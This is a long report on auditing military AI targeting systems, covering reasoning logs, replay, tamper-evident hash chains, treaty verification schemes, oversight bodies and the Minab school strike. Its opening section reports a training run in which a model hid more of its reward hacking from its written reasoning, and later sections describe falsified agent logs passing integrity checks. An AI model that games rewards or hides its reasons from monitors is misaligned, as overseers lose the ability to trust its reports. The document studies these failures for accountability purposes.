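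A language model's written reasoning may not show what caused its answer, because the reasoning is itself an output and can omit things that affected the answer. Suppose a model writes that it recommends a strike because two sensors agree. It might have made the same recommendation with one sensor, because the report's heading contained the word "confirmed". An investigator who read only the reasoning would look for a fault in the sensors and could miss the effect of the heading.

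While developing Gemini 4 Argon, Google examined a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut the designers did not intend. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
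|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone searching the reasoning for signs of hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although the solutions suggested it had grown. In a comparable run after Google stopped making the reasoning visible in this way, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

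The percentages show that training can make a log less informative without making the model behave better. They do not estimate how often a deployed model hides its reasons, because the run was small and was not part of any production model. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). An army that buys a language model should ask the supplier whether it followed the same policy, because the army cannot tell from the stored text alone.

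Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. Investigators may therefore learn years later that an old log is weaker evidence than it seemed.

Written reasoning is still worth storing. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. Investigators have a strong lead if a model writes that it ignored a report because the report was inconvenient, but they learn much less from the absence of such a statement. They should treat the text as a model output, like a score, and not as a reliable account of why the model made a decision.

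### Running the model again

Engineers can test an explanation by rerunning the same version of the model on the same input with the same settings. If the detector again gives the fuel truck a score of 0.87, the log probably contains the right picture and model. They can then change one thing at a time. If the score drops to 0.40 when they edit out the truck's long shadow, the shadow contributed to the mistake. They can also lower the threshold to see which other shapes would have appeared on the screen.

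Anthropic uses a similar method to study why its own and other companies' language models misbehave. The models' written reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision, so researchers also examine how behaviour changes across similar runs or when they remove part of the setup. They aim to distinguish a model that fails to identify a harm from one that identifies it and acts anyway, because the two need different safeguards. The same distinction matters when a model leaves a launcher out of a report, since it may have missed the detection or read it and treated it as unimportant.

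To allow an exact replay, a log must record which version of the model ran and on which chip. The satellite runs a converted version of the detector, which may miss objects that the original finds. Running the original on a ground computer could therefore hide the failure that occurred in orbit. Even with the right version, different chips may round numbers slightly differently. That rarely matters for a score of 0.87, but it could turn 0.8001 into 0.7999, which is below the 0.8 threshold for an alert.

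Language models are harder to replay because their output is usually partly random. Engineers need the full instructions, every document the model was given, its stored memory, the results of any searches it ran and the settings that control the randomness. Even with all of these, they may get a different report each time. If they run the model 100 times and 70 of the reports leave out the second shape, the omission was a likely result of that setup, with a true rate of roughly 60 to 80 percent. The test would not show why the model left the shape out on the day of the strike.

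Investigators also need access to the model. If it runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may update or retire it. A customer may also remove a model at short notice, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. A contract could require the supplier to preserve every version that contributed to a strike for as long as the army keeps the other records.

A replay cannot supply data that nobody collected. In the sample entry, the detection led the scheduling software to point the radar satellite at the road instead of the wooded valley. Engineers can rerun the software and find that it would have chosen the valley without the 0.87 detection, but they cannot find out what the radar would have detected there. The longer a closed loop runs, the more its later images depend on its earlier choices, and the less engineers can learn from a replay about what would have happened otherwise.

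Investigators cannot rerun the commander's decision, but they can show the same screen to 20 other officers and give each of them the same 22 seconds. If 18 order the strike, the screen and the time limit probably explain more of the mistake than the commander's judgement does. The result would be only a rough guide, because the officers would know that their orders would not launch a missile. The test is possible only if the log recorded exactly what the commander saw.

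## How to show that records are complete and unaltered

Rerunning the detector helps investigators only if they can trust the log. Suppose the army gives them a record in which the commander had the report on the fuel truck open for 15 minutes instead of 22 seconds. Before relying on that figure, they need to check the record's integrity (nobody has changed it), completeness (nothing is missing), and authenticity (the device or person named in it really made it).

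A log can be genuine, complete or unaltered without being all three. If the satellite never logged the shape that scored 0.62, its log is incomplete, even if it is genuine and unaltered. If a deputy ordered the strike under the commander's login, the log names the wrong person, even if it is complete and unaltered. If a clerk later changes the viewing time, the log still covers every event but has lost its integrity.

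### How a hash chain works

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes. Most such logs use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed file almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers its own record and the previous entry's hash:

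h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

A toy hash function shows the effect. It adds each record to the previous hash, which starts at zero, then multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 22 to 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score: 87 | 219 | 219 |
| Seconds the report was open: 22 | 917 | 403 |
| Time of the order: 1004 | 077 | 059 |

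Changing the second record also changes the third hash. Anyone who wrote down the original third hash, 077, can recalculate the chain, get 059 and know that something has changed, so this one short number can reveal a change to any of the three entries.

The toy function is far too weak for real use, since 1,022 seconds gives the same hash as 22. With a sound 256-bit function, finding two messages with the same hash by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, according to a formula in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten. Hash functions weaken over time, and researchers eventually produced two different PDFs with the same hash under an older standard, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the result stays secure as long as one of them does. That would suit military records, which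 investigators may need to check decades later.

### What each safeguard supports

A hash chain alone does not protect against someone who controls the whole log, because that person can recalculate every hash. It also does not show whether the latest entries have been deleted. As *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI-assisted genome writing, points out, the opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A checker therefore needs to get the latest hash and the number of entries from a source outside the log.

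| Safeguard | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Integrity | Whether someone rebuilt the whole chain |
| Digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce | Authenticity, and integrity of the signed entry | Who was using the key |
| Sequence numbers | Completeness, because deletions leave gaps | Events that never got a number |
| Write-once storage | Integrity, because nobody can overwrite it | Whether the entry was true, and whether someone removed the disc |
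| Latest hash and entry count lodged with an outside body | Integrity of the whole log, including its end | Events that never reached the log |

Most of these measures are ordinary practice. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes write-once storage, signed hashes, keeping the log on a separate machine, and two-person approval for any deletion.

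### Why a sealed log can be incomplete

All the safeguards in the table protect entries after the system has written them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the system writes a false log. They studied harnesses, the programs that run language-model agents and record what the agents do. They gave one harness a hash chain for its log, then made it leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

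Gaps can also appear without interference. A widely used harness called SWE-agent left actions the model had requested out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, because it logged neither the replies it rejected nor the rejections. People often miss such problems when reading records. When one item was altered in each of 115 records, panels of three human readers identified 37 percent of the altered copies.

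Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model. On a fresh set of runs, checking the log against this ledger detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger tamper protection cannot replace a second record. The proof compares two histories. In the first, an agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the second, it also takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of the log. The signed logs are identical, so a check based only on the log must return the same result for both, and a result of "compliant" would be wrong for the second. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway's record shows four.

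It is easier to prove that a rule was broken than that it was kept. For example, a single authenticated strike with no matching approval in a complete record of approvals would disprove the claim that officers approved every strike. Proving the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any unapproved strike.

In the launcher search, the armoury's count of missiles could serve as that record for strikes, and the ground station that transmits satellite commands could keep one for redirections. Discarded detections are harder to cover because they have no effect outside the satellite. A separate onboard recorder could count the frames leaving the camera, so an auditor could check that the detector's log accounts for each one.

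### Gubrud and Altmann's glass box

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using sealed records to enforce a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. A state could convert one kind into the other with new software, and they considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon had no autonomous option. They instead proposed verifying, after a particular attack, that a person had commanded it.

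1. The operator's console stores what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to inspection, hashes the part of the record leading up to and including the attack command. It stores the hash with the time of the command.
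3. The console's box sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty body regularly collect the hashes and times, and check that the boxes work.
5. If someone alleges that a weapon attacked on its own, the state produces its record of that attack and the treaty body hashes it. If the hashes match, the record is the one that the box sealed at the time.

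Suppose a rival state claims that a drone chose a fuel truck as its target without a human command. The accused state could release the record of that strike and keep all its other strike records secret. Inspectors would check the record's hash and whether the command came before the shot. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a 2014 post by Gubrud and Altmann, added the possibility of random routine inspections, which would also test records that nobody had complained about.

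The scheme can show that a command came from a particular console, but Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving who gave it is difficult. Nor can it show that the person exercised judgement, since a commander who approves a strike after 22 seconds leaves a valid record. Their treaty would also require commanders to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". The launcher search would probably fail that standard, because a model found the vehicle. The sealed record starts shortly before the attack, so it would not cover detections that a satellite discarded an hour earlier. The scheme would also miss any weapon that the state hid from the treaty body, because that weapon would have no glass box.

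### Later proposals and a warning from Iran

Gubrud and Altmann called their design a "conceptual sketch" and wrote a year later that the paper had "not received wide recognition". Nobody appears to have published a trial of the design on a weapon. Researchers have since developed similar ideas for nuclear arms control.

In 2019, Philippe and colleagues proposed a way for North Korea to commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without handing the United States a list of targets. Their scheme would divide the country into 151,200 grid points and hash an entry for each, whether or not it contains a site. It would then hash these hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one hash remained for North Korea to publish. To reveal one site, North Korea would release its entry and about 18 other hashes to prove that the site was on the original list. To test completeness, the United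 States could name a suspicious location, and inspectors would visit if the list showed no site there. An army could similarly publish one hash for a whole day of strikes and later prove that the record of any one strike had not been changed.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove that its warheads comply with a treaty's limits without revealing the underlying data. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could show, without a treaty partner, that missile silos are empty. Public random numbers would select the silos, and satellites would photograph them.

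These mathematical methods cannot force a state to hand over a record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had surveillance cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, Iran. In December 2021 an Iranian official said the agency could not see the images until sanctions ended, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN can’t see images from cameras at nuclear site*. In June 2022 Iran removed all the agency's equipment for monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, and that "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity. The glass box scheme also leaves the records with the state, so a treaty would have to specify what happens if the state refuses to produce them.

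### Lost, late and false records

If an enemy shoots down a drone, investigators may have only the data it has already transmitted. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, in Arms Control Today, reported that IAEA inspectors found one camera's data storage unit missing after an apparent sabotage attack on the Karaj workshop in June 2021. The cameras could not transmit data, so the IAEA had no copy. A drone could send a 256-bit hash of each second of video using less than 0.03 percent of a 1-megabit link. The hashes could not recreate the video, but they would show whether footage recovered from the wreck was genuine. If the footage is gone, investigators should not assume the worst. Zhao would call a claim that depended on the footage undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure.

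A sensor that is out of contact for days must protect its own log. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method for machines that only occasionally reach a trusted computer. After each entry, the machine derives a new secret key from the old one, then erases the old one. Someone who captures the sensor on Wednesday gets Wednesday's key, which cannot unlock or forge Tuesday's entries. The captor can delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion at the next contact. No method can protect entries that the machine writes after its capture.

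Late uploads also leave doubt about timing. A hash uploaded on Thursday proves that the record existed by Thursday. If the record includes a random number that headquarters issued on Monday, the sensor must have made the record after that. It could have done so at any point in those three days, and only the sensor's own clock can narrow the range. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines in the field exchange their latest hashes when they meet, which would give investigators more points of comparison.

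A log can be complete, unaltered and correctly signed but still contain a false reading, such as the wrong position recorded by a spoofed drone. Investigators can find the error only by comparing the position with another source, such as a radar track. The sealed log is still useful because it shows that the crew received the false position at the time and did not invent it afterwards.

### When the operator holds the keys

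An operator who controls the log, the signing key and the checking software can rewrite past records. *BioFirewall* acknowledges this weakness in its current release. NIST warns that privileged users who are subject to an audit may alter records or interfere with the audit, and recommends giving control of the log to a smaller group.

Depositing hashes of the records outside the unit limits undetected tampering to entries made since the last deposit. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) explain in *Agent Flight Recorder* that the right custodian depends on who needs convincing. Write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and two parties who trust the same timestamping service can use that. A public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, helps when the parties cannot agree on a custodian. In the paper's test, deposits for 100,000 events cost $2.30, so cost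 is a poor reason not to make them. An army might deposit hashes with its inspector general for internal cases and with a treaty body for disputes with other states.

Outside deposits still do not stop an operator from writing false entries in the first place. Guarding against that again requires a second record under someone else's control. Wei and Shu propose that the state should own all logging of its military AI. This would protect the state from a supplier that withholds records, but it would not protect the public from a state that falsifies them.

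### Logs as an intelligence prize

Armed forces have good reason to dislike detailed logs, because an enemy who captured thousands of entries could learn where the sensors point and what they miss. The sample entry for the fuel truck, for example, contains the sensor's viewing angle, the detection threshold and a commander's name.

One way to keep the records secret is to encrypt them. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme keeps changing the key, so an enemy who captures the machine still cannot read earlier entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each record its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. This restricts what the auditor can read as long as the operator cooperates. But if a court ordered the release of the key for a whole batch, whoever received it could read every record in the batch.

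The army can hold the encrypted records, another office the keys and an outside body the hashes, so that no single theft yields everything. The log can also point to sensitive material without containing it. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for financial firms. The sample entry already points to the picture, which can stay in a better-protected archive. Adding the picture's hash to the entry would let investigators check that nobody had swapped the file.

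Each of Gubrud and Altmann's identifiers includes a time as well as a hash, so a thief who stole a database of them could learn when and how often a state had used its weapons. They wrote that a stolen database would reveal only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. A state could hide when and how often it used its weapons by lodging one combined hash at the same hour every day. The outside body could then confirm only the day of each record, and would have to rely on the state's own boxes for the exact minute.

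Keeping records for a limited time reduces what an enemy can capture, but it also destroys evidence. Once the army deletes a picture, the remaining hash proves only that some file existed. A state could also use a deletion schedule to get rid of an embarrassing record. Deletion should therefore require two people's approval and stop as soon as anyone reports an incident. The army could delete most pictures after a few months, keep scores and hashes for years, and keep the pictures used for each strike until the deadline for complaints has passed.

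## Who audits the systems and what they can find out

Sealed logs and stored pictures help only if someone other than the operators examines them. In an audit, that person checks them against a stated standard, such as a law or a test requirement. Auditors can work before a system enters service, while it is in use, or after it has harmed someone.

| Stage | Who examines the system | What they can see | What they can force |
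|---|---|---|---|
| Before fielding | Military lawyers | Design documents and test results | Can advise that a weapon is unlawful |
| Before fielding | The Pentagon's operational testers | Test data and live trials | Can only report, unless Kelly's bill gives them a veto |
| In use | Programme offices, and an incident repository if Congress creates one | Monitoring data and operators' reports | Programme offices can retrain or withdraw a model |
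| In use | Inspectors general, legislators and intelligence review bodies | Classified records | Mostly recommendations, though legislators can withhold money |
| After harm | Military investigators | The unit's records and witnesses | Commanders decide what to do with their findings |
| After harm | Journalists and groups such as Airwars | Public images, witnesses and leaks | Nothing, beyond public pressure |

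### Before a system enters service

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military lawyers also review new weapons. They rely heavily on tests run by other people, which is a problem with trained models. Human Rights Watch told diplomats that AI systems are hard to test by traditional methods, and argued that a state cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not understand well enough. The lawyers must also decide whether software that only finds launchers is a means of warfare, because they have no duty to review it if they decide it is not.

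The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation oversees trials under realistic conditions and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. The certification in Kelly's bill would give the director a veto over unsupervised weapons. The director would have to see new tests after any significant software update or change in the operating environment. Within 18 months, the director would have to publish testing standards, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. Those benchmarks matter because a detector and a reviewer can pass separate tests but still fail as a pair if the reviewer approves whatever the detector flags. The veto would not apply to the satellite's launcher detector, because it does not engage targets.

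Retesting takes a lot of work. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon picks a wrong target less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 300 trials without an error. If engineers update the model four times a year and each update restarts the count, one weapon needs about 1,200 trials a year, and more if testers want separate results for snow, decoys and jamming. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. After such a cut, the office would probably either delay weapons or certify them on weaker evidence.

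Reporting results separately for different conditions is worth the effort. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. A commander who had seen only the overall figure would not have known about that drop. The models may have improved since then.

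The Pentagon's purchasing rules do not ensure that anyone examines human oversight during the planning phase. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took a hypothetical targeting system through that phase of the Pentagon's main route for buying software, along with an ordinary flight-planning program for comparison. The targeting system combined imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. They rated the official guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

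The guidance was explicit on testing but only partial on the other four, which included human oversight. The Pentagon has many principles about oversight, but this purchasing route doesn't require a dedicated oversight document or set a fixed point at which a reviewer checks that people can override the system. Each programme office has to work this out for itself. The guidance also doesn't clearly require a record linking each release to its training data, model weights and settings. Without that record, an investigator who finds "Detector 4.2" in a log may be unable to find out what that version was trained on.

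One person made all the ratings, and the study did not cover real programmes, some of which may do more than the guidance requires. The absence of the document and checkpoint is easier to verify than the ratings, because anyone can check the published rules.

### Near misses

Someone also has to keep checking a system after it enters service. Lugo and Davis found that the guidance calls for monitoring but does not specify how far performance must fall before a programme has to retrain a model or seek new approval. Staff may therefore treat a retrained model as a routine software update.

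Operators' reports could reveal problems that this monitoring misses. Suppose an officer rejects a nomination because the "launcher" is a school bus, then moves on to the next one. Nobody is hurt, but the same detector may make the same mistake at ten other headquarters the next day. Kelly's proposed incident repository would collect such near misses.

Near misses are useful mainly because there are more of them than wrong strikes. An army might make two wrong strikes in a year while its reviewers stop another 100 wrong nominations. If outdated database entries cause 40 percent of all these errors, there is a 36 percent chance that neither strike involved one, in which case investigators who studied only the strikes would miss the problem. About 40 of the 100 near misses would involve one.

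The repository could contain only errors that somebody noticed, so it would leave out launchers that the software dropped from its output. The number of reports also rises when reviewers become more careful, so a commander who punishes units for high numbers will soon receive fewer reports and learn less about errors.

Aviation safety reporting, Kelly's model for the repository, protects the people who report. In American civil aviation, pilots send their reports to NASA, which neither licenses nor punishes them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

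Armed forces would find this hard to copy, because the officer who receives a report may also decide whether the person who filed it is promoted, and a mistaken strike may lead to a criminal investigation. The bill would let operators raise concerns about a system's reliability or its displays "without fear of reprisal". That wording does not clearly protect an officer who admits approving a wrong target, or an image analyst who does not operate the system, though either may know more about a near miss than anyone else.

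The repository would also be less independent and less open than the aviation scheme. The defence secretary would run it, and Congress's defence committees would receive a classified briefing at least twice a year. NASA publishes anonymous reports that any airline or manufacturer can read. The Pentagon cannot publish a list of its sensors' weaknesses, but an office outside the chain of command could receive the reports and remove the names.

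### Overseers of intelligence agencies

Much of the launcher search takes place inside intelligence agencies, which have their own overseers. In the United States, NGA and the NRO each have an inspector general who reports to the agency's director and to Congress, and who can demand the agency's records. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, but must explain this to Congress. Congressional committees have stronger powers because they can demand testimony and withhold money.

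In Britain, a senior judge serves as Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The commissioner's inspectors examine how agencies use surveillance powers, and the office's judges must approve most of the more intrusive warrants before they take effect. The judges can block an activity by refusing a warrant, which an inspector general cannot do. But the office oversees surveillance such as phone tapping and bulk data collection, so a model that searches satellite images for launchers would probably fall outside its remit.

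The Dutch review committee, CTIVD, checks whether the country's civilian and military intelligence services obey the law. It can investigate everything the two services do, and it publishes its results and advises ministers. Its reports are unusually detailed, and several concern automated processing.

### What the Dutch auditors found

In June 2026 CTIVD completed an audit of how the AIVD and MIVD process bulk datasets, *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026). Bulk datasets are collections of personal data, sometimes with millions of rows, mostly about people of no interest to the services. Analysts use them to look up details such as the owner of a phone number, and software searches them for unknown threats.

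The auditors followed the data from when the services load it onto their systems until they delete it, and compared practice with legal requirements at each step. The law requires the services, for example, to discard data they do not need, record in writing which employees may see which data, and enforce those limits with technical controls. The audit did not cover how the services acquire the data or share it with foreign partners.

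CTIVD concluded that the law's safeguards were adequate but that the services were not applying several of them properly. Datasets were scattered across departments with no central control, and the services had failed to recognise some collections as bulk data. Several employees could open restricted datasets without authorisation or after losing it, which was unlawful. CTIVD also found the logging of who had accessed which data inadequate, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

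That reply also shows the limits of the committee's power. Ministers accepted most of the recommendations and promised more logging, but said the level of detail would depend on what was technically feasible. They agreed to study tools that trace each piece of data from its origin to its final use, but warned about storage capacity. They rejected a framework for deciding when to assess datasets together. CTIVD had argued that analysts can combine results from several datasets, which may intrude on privacy more than any one dataset does. Ministers replied that the framework could place even harmless datasets under heavy restrictions. CTIVD makes binding decisions on extending how long the services may use some datasets, but it could not overrule ministers on this recommendation.

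Another CTIVD audit, *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, examines how the services filter intercepted data. Authorities can approve an interception on condition that a filter limits what the services keep, but the services can then search the same stream with search terms from other investigations. The law allows this, though CTIVD questions whether legislators foresaw it. The mapping detector whose alerts reach a targeting cell raises the same problem.

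Neither audit measured how many relevant items the software missed. The committee checks lawfulness, but a lawful filter can still miss a third of the launchers. An auditor of the launcher search would also need to test its accuracy by checking the pictures the software discarded.

### Checking a sample of the log

No auditor could read every entry in a large log, so intelligence overseers already check samples. US Justice Department lawyers review samples of the FBI's searches of intercepted communications to see whether each had a proper reason. The Dutch oversight committee, CTIVD, planned sample checks of automated data analysis and data reduction for its *Voortgangsrapportage III*, but the pandemic prevented it from finishing them, so it used provisional findings.

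Auditors could check target approvals in the same way. The Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day would produce roughly 10,200 approvals a month. If auditors picked 400 at random and found that the reviewer never opened the picture in 40 of them, they could estimate that this happened in 10 percent of all approvals, with a likely range of 7 to 13 percent. At 15 minutes per approval, the check would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half weeks.

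As with the dropped tiles, random samples are poor at finding rare faults. If five of the month's targets were schools, the sample would have only about an 18 percent chance of including any of them. Auditors should also check every approval in risky groups, such as targets near a school on a recent map or approvals that took less than ten seconds. Auditors have to choose the entries themselves, because the agency could leave out embarrassing ones.

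Auditors can learn even from missing records. In an earlier audit of undercover online agents, CTIVD could not find the request for permission to use one agent and recorded this as a breach of the law. Military auditors could likewise treat a strike with no stored picture or named approver as a failure, even if it hit the right target.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead, most of whom were children, range from about 150 to 180.

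The evidence for a data error is strong. The school stood next to, or within, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US Central Command nevertheless relied on coordinates from outdated defence intelligence data, according to preliminary findings described in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

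The role of AI is much less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took a similar view. Military experts told the outlet it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. Without that comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

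In September, Bloomberg gave AI a larger role in the strike. Citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, it blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates AI's role, since AI is only one of the four causes. But Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

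These accounts can all be true, because "overreliance on AI" describes a human failing as well as a technical one. The database was wrong before Maven used it, and people failed to correct it. Maven could still have contributed by moving the site up a list, or by producing targets so quickly that staff skipped a check they would once have made.

The companies' statements do little to settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), but that is weak reassurance while the relevant records are secret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final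 decision. Even if they are right, that person may have seen only a plausible entry on a list.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike on an Iranian girls' school but has not published its findings. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited in a CNN report carried by KEYT. Central Command then kept that version. In May the command's head said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

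### Records that would settle the AI's role

Five kinds of record would answer most of the open questions, if the military kept them.

| Question | Record needed | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the database list a military site? | The entry's history, its last review date and the note about the school | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Did Maven put the site on the strike list? | The time the site first appeared, and who or what added it | Central Command |
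| Did Maven raise its priority? | The ranking before and after Maven processed it | Central Command |
| Did a language model describe the site? | The documents the model received and the text it produced | Central Command |
| Could a reviewer have noticed the error? | The pictures and notes each reviewer opened, and for how long | Central Command |

Knowing when the site was added to the list would be especially useful. If planners had chosen it years earlier and Maven only displayed their choice, the same strike could have happened without AI. If Maven first recommended it, investigators could rerun the software with the school correctly labelled and see whether it still recommended the site. They would also have to find out how many targets each reviewer had that day.

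The general leading the inquiry could presumably see all these records. Members of Congress with the right clearance could see them if the Pentagon handed them over or a committee compelled it to. The UN mission and the families in Minab cannot compel the Pentagon to release them. Judging by Amodei's answer, Anthropic has not seen the records either.

Outside investigators can sometimes obtain an admission without these records. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, and the Independent newspaper revealed that the US had acknowledged a civilian death in a series of strikes in February 2024. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that the US said at the time that Maven had assisted those strikes. The admission did not establish whether Maven had made a mistake.

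Kelly's bill would create a Pentagon office to coordinate investigations of civilian harm and report regularly to Congress. The office would have an ongoing duty to follow such cases, but it would answer to the defence secretary, who could still delay publication.

### Britain's missing register

Britain has less to audit because it does not systematically record allegations of civilian harm. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that it has no central register in its *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), which summarises an independent consultant's study. Experts compare each allegation with strike records and dismiss most of them, either for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating there. The ministry does not systematically record why it dismissed them, and its targeting policy does not set out who should investigate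 or how.

The ministry points to its precautions before a strike, which include long surveillance, legal advice and cautious estimates of civilian harm. The consultant found these robust. The lack of credible allegations is weak evidence that they work if the ministry has poor means of learning about harm, though many officials regarded it as proof. If British strikes had harmed civilians on 20 occasions, and each had a 10 percent chance of producing evidence the ministry would accept, there would be a 39 percent chance that it accepted one case or none. In ten years of bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, Britain accepted killing one civilian, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*. The true number could be very low, but that can't be inferred from the number Britain accepted.

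Airwars went to a tribunal to obtain the documents on that one death. In January 2026 the judges ruled for the ministry but criticised the lack of any published procedure for handling civilian harm. The ministry also will not publish the consultant's full study (Airwars, *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools*, 2026).

AI makes the gap more serious. The consultant doubted that Britain could keep up its careful checks in a large, fast war, the kind in which armed forces most want AI targeting. Meanwhile, the ministry has given exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls to a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. If the ministry recorded each allegation with the reason for dismissing it, auditors could later check whether strikes that used AI recommendations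 led to more allegations than other strikes.

### Does secrecy rule out independent audit?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies object that an outside auditor would have to see secrets that could help an enemy. Several countries have responded by giving independent auditors security clearances. In October 2025, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) began examining how the country's security agencies use and govern AI. By law, NSIRA has full and timely access to classified and legally privileged information, except Cabinet confidences, according to its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025).

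Security-cleared auditors find things that agencies would rather not publicise. NSIRA found that Canada's signals intelligence agency had broken the law while working with the domestic security service. The Dutch committee's audit of bulk datasets has no secret version or annex, so the public can read the same report as ministers. The report describes unlawful access and poor logging without naming the datasets or the people in them. An auditor could similarly publish the share of target approvals in which nobody opened the picture, without revealing any target.

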